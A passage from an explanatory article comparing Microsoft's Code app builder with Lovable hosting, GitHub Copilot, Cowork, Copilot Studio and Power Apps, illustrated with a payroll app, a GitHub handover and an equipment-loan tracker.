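The best evidence for this is Microsoft's partnership with the app-building service Lovable. Toh (2026) announced it in *Lovable + Microsoft* on 28 September, the day Niiranen's argument appeared. Once Lovable has built an app, the user connects Copilot Managed Runtime and publishes the app. Lovable then packages it with Microsoft's software kit and places it in the customer's tenant. Colleagues open it with their work login, and administrators find it in the same list as every other app.

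Toh gives the example of a finance team that builds an app to read suppliers' statements from an Outlook inbox, compare them with the company's accounts and flag unpaid invoices. Lovable says people have started more than 70 million projects in its tool, and that many of those inside companies already relied on Microsoft data, such as a tracker based on a SharePoint list. These apps worked for the teams that made them, but offering one to the whole company was, in Toh's words, "a separate project".

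The arrangement lets Lovable sell to firms whose IT departments would not allow company data on an unfamiliar server. Microsoft can earn money from apps built with a competitor's tool, since running them on the service consumes credits. Lan Roche, Lovable's head of global partnerships, wrote that "to IT it's just another Microsoft app", so its maker spends less time asking for permission. That might not fully reassure an IT department, because Entra and the connector rules limit who can reach a Lovable app and what data it can use, but they don't fix any flaws in its code.

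Niiranen also studied slides from a Power Platform conference and concluded that Microsoft clearly wants people to move apps from other popular tools to its service. Niiranen used the slides because Microsoft had not yet advertised these plans widely or put them on its public roadmap. Later evidence supports this conclusion. In November Microsoft listed GitHub Copilot, the code editor VS Code and third-party tools alongside its own app builders as places to start building an app. It also quoted Tao Zhang, co-founder of the AI agent company Manus, whose customers will be able to run their apps on Microsoft's service.

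This shows that Microsoft wants to host other companies' apps. It is weaker evidence that hosting matters more to Microsoft than Code does, because the two support each other. Someone who builds in Code needs somewhere to publish, and a company that has set up the hosting service has one less reason to forbid Code. Niiranen also asks whether customers will want to move apps they have already built in Lovable. Toh's announcement, made while the hosting service was still in preview, does not include the number of apps that have moved.

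If many customers move their apps, the tool an employee builds with will matter less. A clerk without a Copilot licence might describe the overtime app to Lovable and publish it to the same tenant under the same rules. The IT department would still have to allow the connection to the timesheets, and the clerk would still need to find a colleague willing to take the app over later.

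## How Code differs from GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's other building tools

Besides Lovable, the alternatives to Code include other Microsoft tools. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Microsoft announced at least five tools that build an app from a description, and it scheduled two of them for retirement on 30 November 2026. It also offers GitHub Copilot for professional developers and Power Apps for people who build business software with little code. The choice of tool affects who can open the finished app and who can take it over later.

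### What Code shares with GitHub Copilot

Microsoft says that Code and GitHub Copilot have the same "underlying agentic technology", though it intends them for different kinds of work. Niiranen and Quickenden say the shared part is the harness, the software around the AI model. Microsoft has not said how much else the two products have in common.

Two products can share a harness and still differ. Microsoft has also made this one generally available in Copilot Studio, its separate tool for building agents and workflows, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft opens GitHub Copilot harness for Copilot Studio agents*. There it can run an agent that edits PowerPoint decks and never writes an app. Thurrott's *Build 2026* reports the general release of a software development kit, a set of ready-made components that outside programmers can use to build other tools on GitHub Copilot's technology.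 Still, the shared technology suggests that Code's agent is a serious one and that improvements for developers may also reach Code's users.

Developers usually use GitHub Copilot to work on a program that already exists. They might ask it to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page, for example. Code's users more often start with no program, only a problem at work and some emails, meetings and documents that explain it. GitHub Copilot comes in several forms, including a terminal tool, a desktop app that runs several agents at once, and a cloud agent that studies a project, plans a change and writes it.

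Developers using GitHub Copilot spend much of their time looking at code and proposed changes to it, while someone using Code can work from the live preview alone. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot through separate plans, whereas Code uses an organisation's Copilot Credits. A developer whose employer pays for GitHub Copilot would therefore still need a Copilot licence and some credits to use Code at work.

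Microsoft doesn't want developers to switch from GitHub Copilot to Code. In the launch text that Gibson reprinted, Microsoft tells companies that their developers will "continue to use GitHub Copilot for their day-to-day work". Developers may still find Code handy for a small job outside their main project, such as building a widget that shows the day's meetings and deadlines.

Quickenden compares Code with Claude Code and Codex, which also turn plain-language requests into working programs. GitHub lists agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Codex, among the third-party coding agents that developers can use within GitHub Copilot, so Microsoft treats the two companies as suppliers as well as rivals. Microsoft also uses the same open format as Claude Code for Cowork's skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of task. Code's main advantage for an office worker is its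 ready-made connection to Microsoft 365 and to a place where colleagues can open the finished app.

### Handing a project to engineers

When an app becomes more than its maker can handle, the maker can use Code to pass it to engineers through GitHub. The maker connects the project to a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. This can be a new repository or one the engineers already use.

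The maker then opens a draft pull request. A pull request is a request to the people in charge of a repository to add a set of changes to the main version of the program. It shows which lines the maker has added, altered or removed, and reviewers can comment on each one. Draft status means that the work is unfinished, and nobody can merge the changes on GitHub until someone marks the pull request as ready.

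Suppose the payroll clerk hands over the overtime app this way. An engineer notices that the app rounds each shift to the nearest half hour, and asks in a comment whether the company's pay rules require that. The clerk replies that the rules round only the weekly total. For someone who worked three shifts of 8 hours and 10 minutes, the app has been counting 24 hours instead of 24 and a half. The engineer corrects the formula, perhaps with GitHub Copilot's help, and the pull request shows which lines changed.

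This is a much better handover than emailing a folder of files, but the first review can still take a long time. Pull requests save the most work when engineers are reviewing a small change to a program they already know. When the whole app is new, they have to read all of it or decide which parts to skip. The list of changes also shows what the program does but not why. If the clerk has set a later deadline for one site because its night shift always reports late, the clerk should give that reason in the pull request, or an engineer tidying the code may remove the exception.

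Code works without a GitHub account, as Quickenden notes, but only someone with an account and access to a company's repository can put the project there. Nobody is obliged to respond to a pull request, so if the engineering team has no time for a payroll app, the draft could go unread for months while the clerk's colleagues keep using the old version.

Microsoft says that after the handover, contributors can keep working in the tools where they are "most productive". This suggests the clerk could keep describing changes in Code while the engineers use GitHub Copilot. This could work well if everyone works from the latest version. If the clerk's copy is out of date, Code's agent might bring back the rounding mistake, and a reviewer would have to spot it among the other changes.

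### Building apps in Cowork and Copilot Studio

On 10 September 2026, two weeks before the announcement of Code, Cunningham announced app building in Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio. In Cowork, the user calls up the "/app" skill and describes what the app should do. This suits someone already using Cowork for a larger task. For example, a sales manager who has asked it to prepare for a trade fair could also ask for a small app for the team to record the people it meets.

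Many beginners may come across app building in Cowork before they try Code. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* describes Cowork as the fastest-growing feature in the history of the Frontier program. But in October Microsoft still restricted Cowork's app-building skill to Frontier customers with Copilot licences.

Copilot Studio has a different purpose. Directions on Microsoft's *Apps Low-code* describes it as a set of low-code tools that let makers create agents. Makers are people who build software for their own work without being professional developers. They can now build an app in Copilot Studio along with the agents and workflows for the same process. For holiday requests, the app could provide the form, a workflow could send each request to the right manager, and an agent could tell employees how many days they have left.

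According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft adds native app building to Copilot Studio*, the maker describes the desired result, the users, the data and the actions the app needs. Developers can then inspect and refine the underlying code. Constellation Research advises customers to estimate usage costs before giving more employees access, because Microsoft charges for both building and running the apps.

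Cunningham expected the public preview in Copilot Studio to roll out within about a week, but Microsoft told administrators on 13 October that the rollout had only recently started and would continue gradually by region. Builders there use credits from the environment they are working in. According to Microsoft's migration guide, they need access to Copilot Studio but not a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. An employee who can't open Code may therefore be able to build an app in Copilot Studio.

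Niiranen uses the name "Managed Apps" for apps that people generate in these tools without using Power Apps or its database. He reports that Cowork, Copilot Studio and Code can all produce an app built with React, a widely used JavaScript library for interactive web pages. All three can publish to Copilot Managed Runtime, Microsoft's hosting service. Colleagues who open a shared loan tracker may therefore be unable to tell which tool its maker used.

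Even specialists divide up the tools differently. jcgonzalezmartin names Code and Copilot Studio as the two main options for vibe coding with Microsoft 365 and Power Platform, and leaves out Cowork. Microsoft plans to automate the choice between Chat, Cowork and Code. Copilot Studio isn't included, so employees will still have to know when a job needs it.

### Power Apps, Dataverse and App Builder

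Power Apps is much older than the other app builders. Directions on Microsoft describes it as a tool that "citizen developers", another name for makers, use to create line-of-business apps. These apps handle a company's core work, such as recording safety inspections or processing orders. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Making business apps smarter with AI, Copilot, and agents in Power Apps* emphasised that applications hold a company's business rules, permissions and knowledge of how work gets done.

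Many of these apps keep their records in Dataverse, Power Platform's managed database, which stores information in linked tables. A company could have one table of employees and another of laptops, and link each laptop to its current user. If an employee moves to another office, someone changes the address once and every app that uses the table shows the new one. Administrators can also decide centrally who may see which rows. A spreadsheet is much quicker to start, but such links and rules are harder to maintain in one.

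Power Apps has AI features that resemble Code in some respects. According to Collab365 Spaces' *The Power Apps tutorial changed underneath you*, makers with the necessary permissions can generate an app and its Dataverse tables from a description. Copilot can also write formulas, but only for one property of one control at a time, such as the colour of a button, and the formulas can be wrong. Microsoft's *The Power Apps Builder’s Guide for Choosing the Right Path* describes a feature that generates a whole React page inside an existing app. The feature works only with Dataverse data, and developers can also use it through GitHub Copilot's terminal tool.

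Microsoft is still developing Power Apps. Treacy (2026) published a new round of feature updates in *What's new in Power Platform* on 10 November. But Niiranen sees Microsoft moving away from Dataverse as the centre of everything, and points out that it is ending Dataverse for Teams, a free version that came with Microsoft Teams. Microsoft will delete the remaining Dataverse for Teams databases by October 2027. This mostly affects small teams that relied on the free version, and does not suggest that companies will soon lose their main Power Apps systems.

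App Builder, the agent Microsoft released to Frontier customers in October 2025, had a simpler purpose. Microsoft said the agent made "lightweight, interactive apps" and suggested using it to try out ideas quickly or turn complicated data into interactive charts. Microsoft also let Frontier customers build a small app, such as a form for rating suppliers, on a page within Copilot and publish it to App Builder when it needed storage and administrative controls.

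On 12 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it would retire App Builder and Power Apps Vibe. The notice, quoted in Niiranen's *From preview to preview* (2026), said that makers could not create new apps in either tool from mid-October. Niiranen thinks it fair to ask whether anyone was using these tools and, if so, whether Microsoft should have removed them so suddenly. App Builder had reached only some Frontier users, but Microsoft had switched on Power Apps Vibe by default and advertised it worldwide, although it worked only in US environments.

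| Tool | What it makes | Intended user | Where the result runs | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Apps, dashboards, widgets and automations | Employees who are not software engineers; home users | The user's device or Copilot Managed Runtime | Frontier early access; preview for some home users |
| GitHub Copilot | New code and changes to existing software | Professional developers | Wherever the developers choose | On sale in its own plans |
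| App building in Copilot Cowork | Business apps | Employees with a Copilot licence | Copilot Managed Runtime | Frontier early access (October) |
| App building in Copilot Studio | Apps that work alongside agents and workflows | Makers, with help from developers | Copilot Managed Runtime | Public preview, spreading by region (October) |
| Power Apps | Line-of-business apps, often with data in Dataverse | Makers and developers | Power Platform | Established product, still receiving updates |
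| App Builder | Small interactive apps | Employees with a Copilot licence | Microsoft 365 | Retirement date 30 November |

### An equipment-loan tracker as it grows

Suppose an office manager lends out 40 laptops, projectors and cameras, tracks them in a notebook, and wants to see what is out, who has it and when it is due back. Code would suit this well, because it can keep the tracker on the manager's computer and show overdue items in a desktop widget. An Excel workbook would do nearly the same job without using any credits. Excel is probably the better choice if the manager mainly wants a list, but Code makes it easier to put a reminder on the desktop.

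Six colleagues then start lending out equipment too, so the tracker has to move from the manager's computer to a shared service. Two colleagues can now both see that the last projector is available, promise it to different people and click "lend". Unless the program checks availability again when it saves each loan, it may record both. The manager could use the preview alone for weeks without seeing this happen, so the request to Code should mention that two people may try to lend the same item at once.

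Code and Cowork suit the team's version about equally well. If the manager expects the tracker to grow, Cowork has the advantage that people can open its apps in Copilot Studio and keep editing them there. Microsoft's notice about this doesn't mention apps made with Code. Code instead has a documented route to GitHub, which is more useful if the company has engineers who could take over the project.

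A year later, the company wants all 3,000 employees in its eight offices to borrow equipment through the tracker. Managers must approve loans of items worth more than $1,000, each office may change only its own stock, and the personnel department wants to know what equipment employees still have when they leave. The original tracker meets only a small part of these requirements.

Copilot Studio suits the new version because approvals and reminders are workflows, and an agent could answer questions such as whether the Leeds office has a spare camera. But few companies should base an important process for 3,000 people on a preview, so Power Apps is the safer choice for now, especially if the company already keeps its employee and equipment records in Dataverse. Power Apps would take longer to learn, and somebody would have to arrange suitable licences for the employees who use the app.

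The company could also keep the tracker in Code and have engineers develop it through GitHub. This would make most sense if the tracker has unusual rules or must connect to an old purchasing system. For ordinary equipment loans, a company of this size might do better to buy an existing product, because thousands of other organisations need almost the same thing.

Moving from one tool to another may mean rebuilding the app, as it did for users of Power Apps Vibe. The office manager can prepare for a move by keeping the loan records in a SharePoint list from the start. The company would then have to rebuild only the app's screens and would still have its record of who has each laptop.

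### A new kind of tool or a better version of old ones

Neither Code's intended audience nor the idea of building software by describing it is new. Microsoft presents Code as new and says in its launch text that the tool takes the building of software "outside the realm of developers alone", but it had promised much the same with App Builder in 2025 and with Power Apps before that.

The technology gives Microsoft's view stronger support. Niiranen, who dismissed App Builder as a demo, writes that this time there is "an actual platform play" behind the prompts. The apps have a version history and proper hosting, and administrators can find and control them.

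However, most of these improvements are not specific to Code. Apps from Cowork and Copilot Studio can use the same hosting service and controls, and Copilot Studio agents can run on the same harness. Code's more distinctive features are the option to keep projects on the user's own computer, the desktop widgets, the terminal and the route to GitHub. A payroll clerk who never opens the code could benefit from a widget or a program that sorts local files, but would gain little by choosing Code over Cowork for an app that the whole department shares.

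The terminal and the editable code are more useful to people with some technical knowledge. One person quoted in Reworked's article on App Builder expected that tool to attract "power users", people outside the IT department who already make databases and workflows for their own jobs. Code seems even better suited to them, because they can start from a description, then correct a formula by hand or send the project to an engineer when they get stuck.

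On balance, Code is a better-built version of Microsoft's earlier attempts. Its most important addition is the route to GitHub, which lets engineers continue from a non-programmer's first draft in the process they already use, instead of rebuilding it in another tool.

Niiranen's complaint about previews is still a reason for caution. Power Apps Vibe was the headline feature of Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2025, but eleven months later makers could no longer start new apps in it. Niiranen asks whether each year's previews will now replace those of the year before. Microsoft has invested much more in the hosting behind Code, so Code is less likely to be discontinued as quickly. Customers who want more protection can keep important projects in their company's own GitHub repository. If Microsoft withdrew Code, their engineers would still have the program, although they might have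 to rewrite the parts that depend on Microsoft's hosting and data connections.
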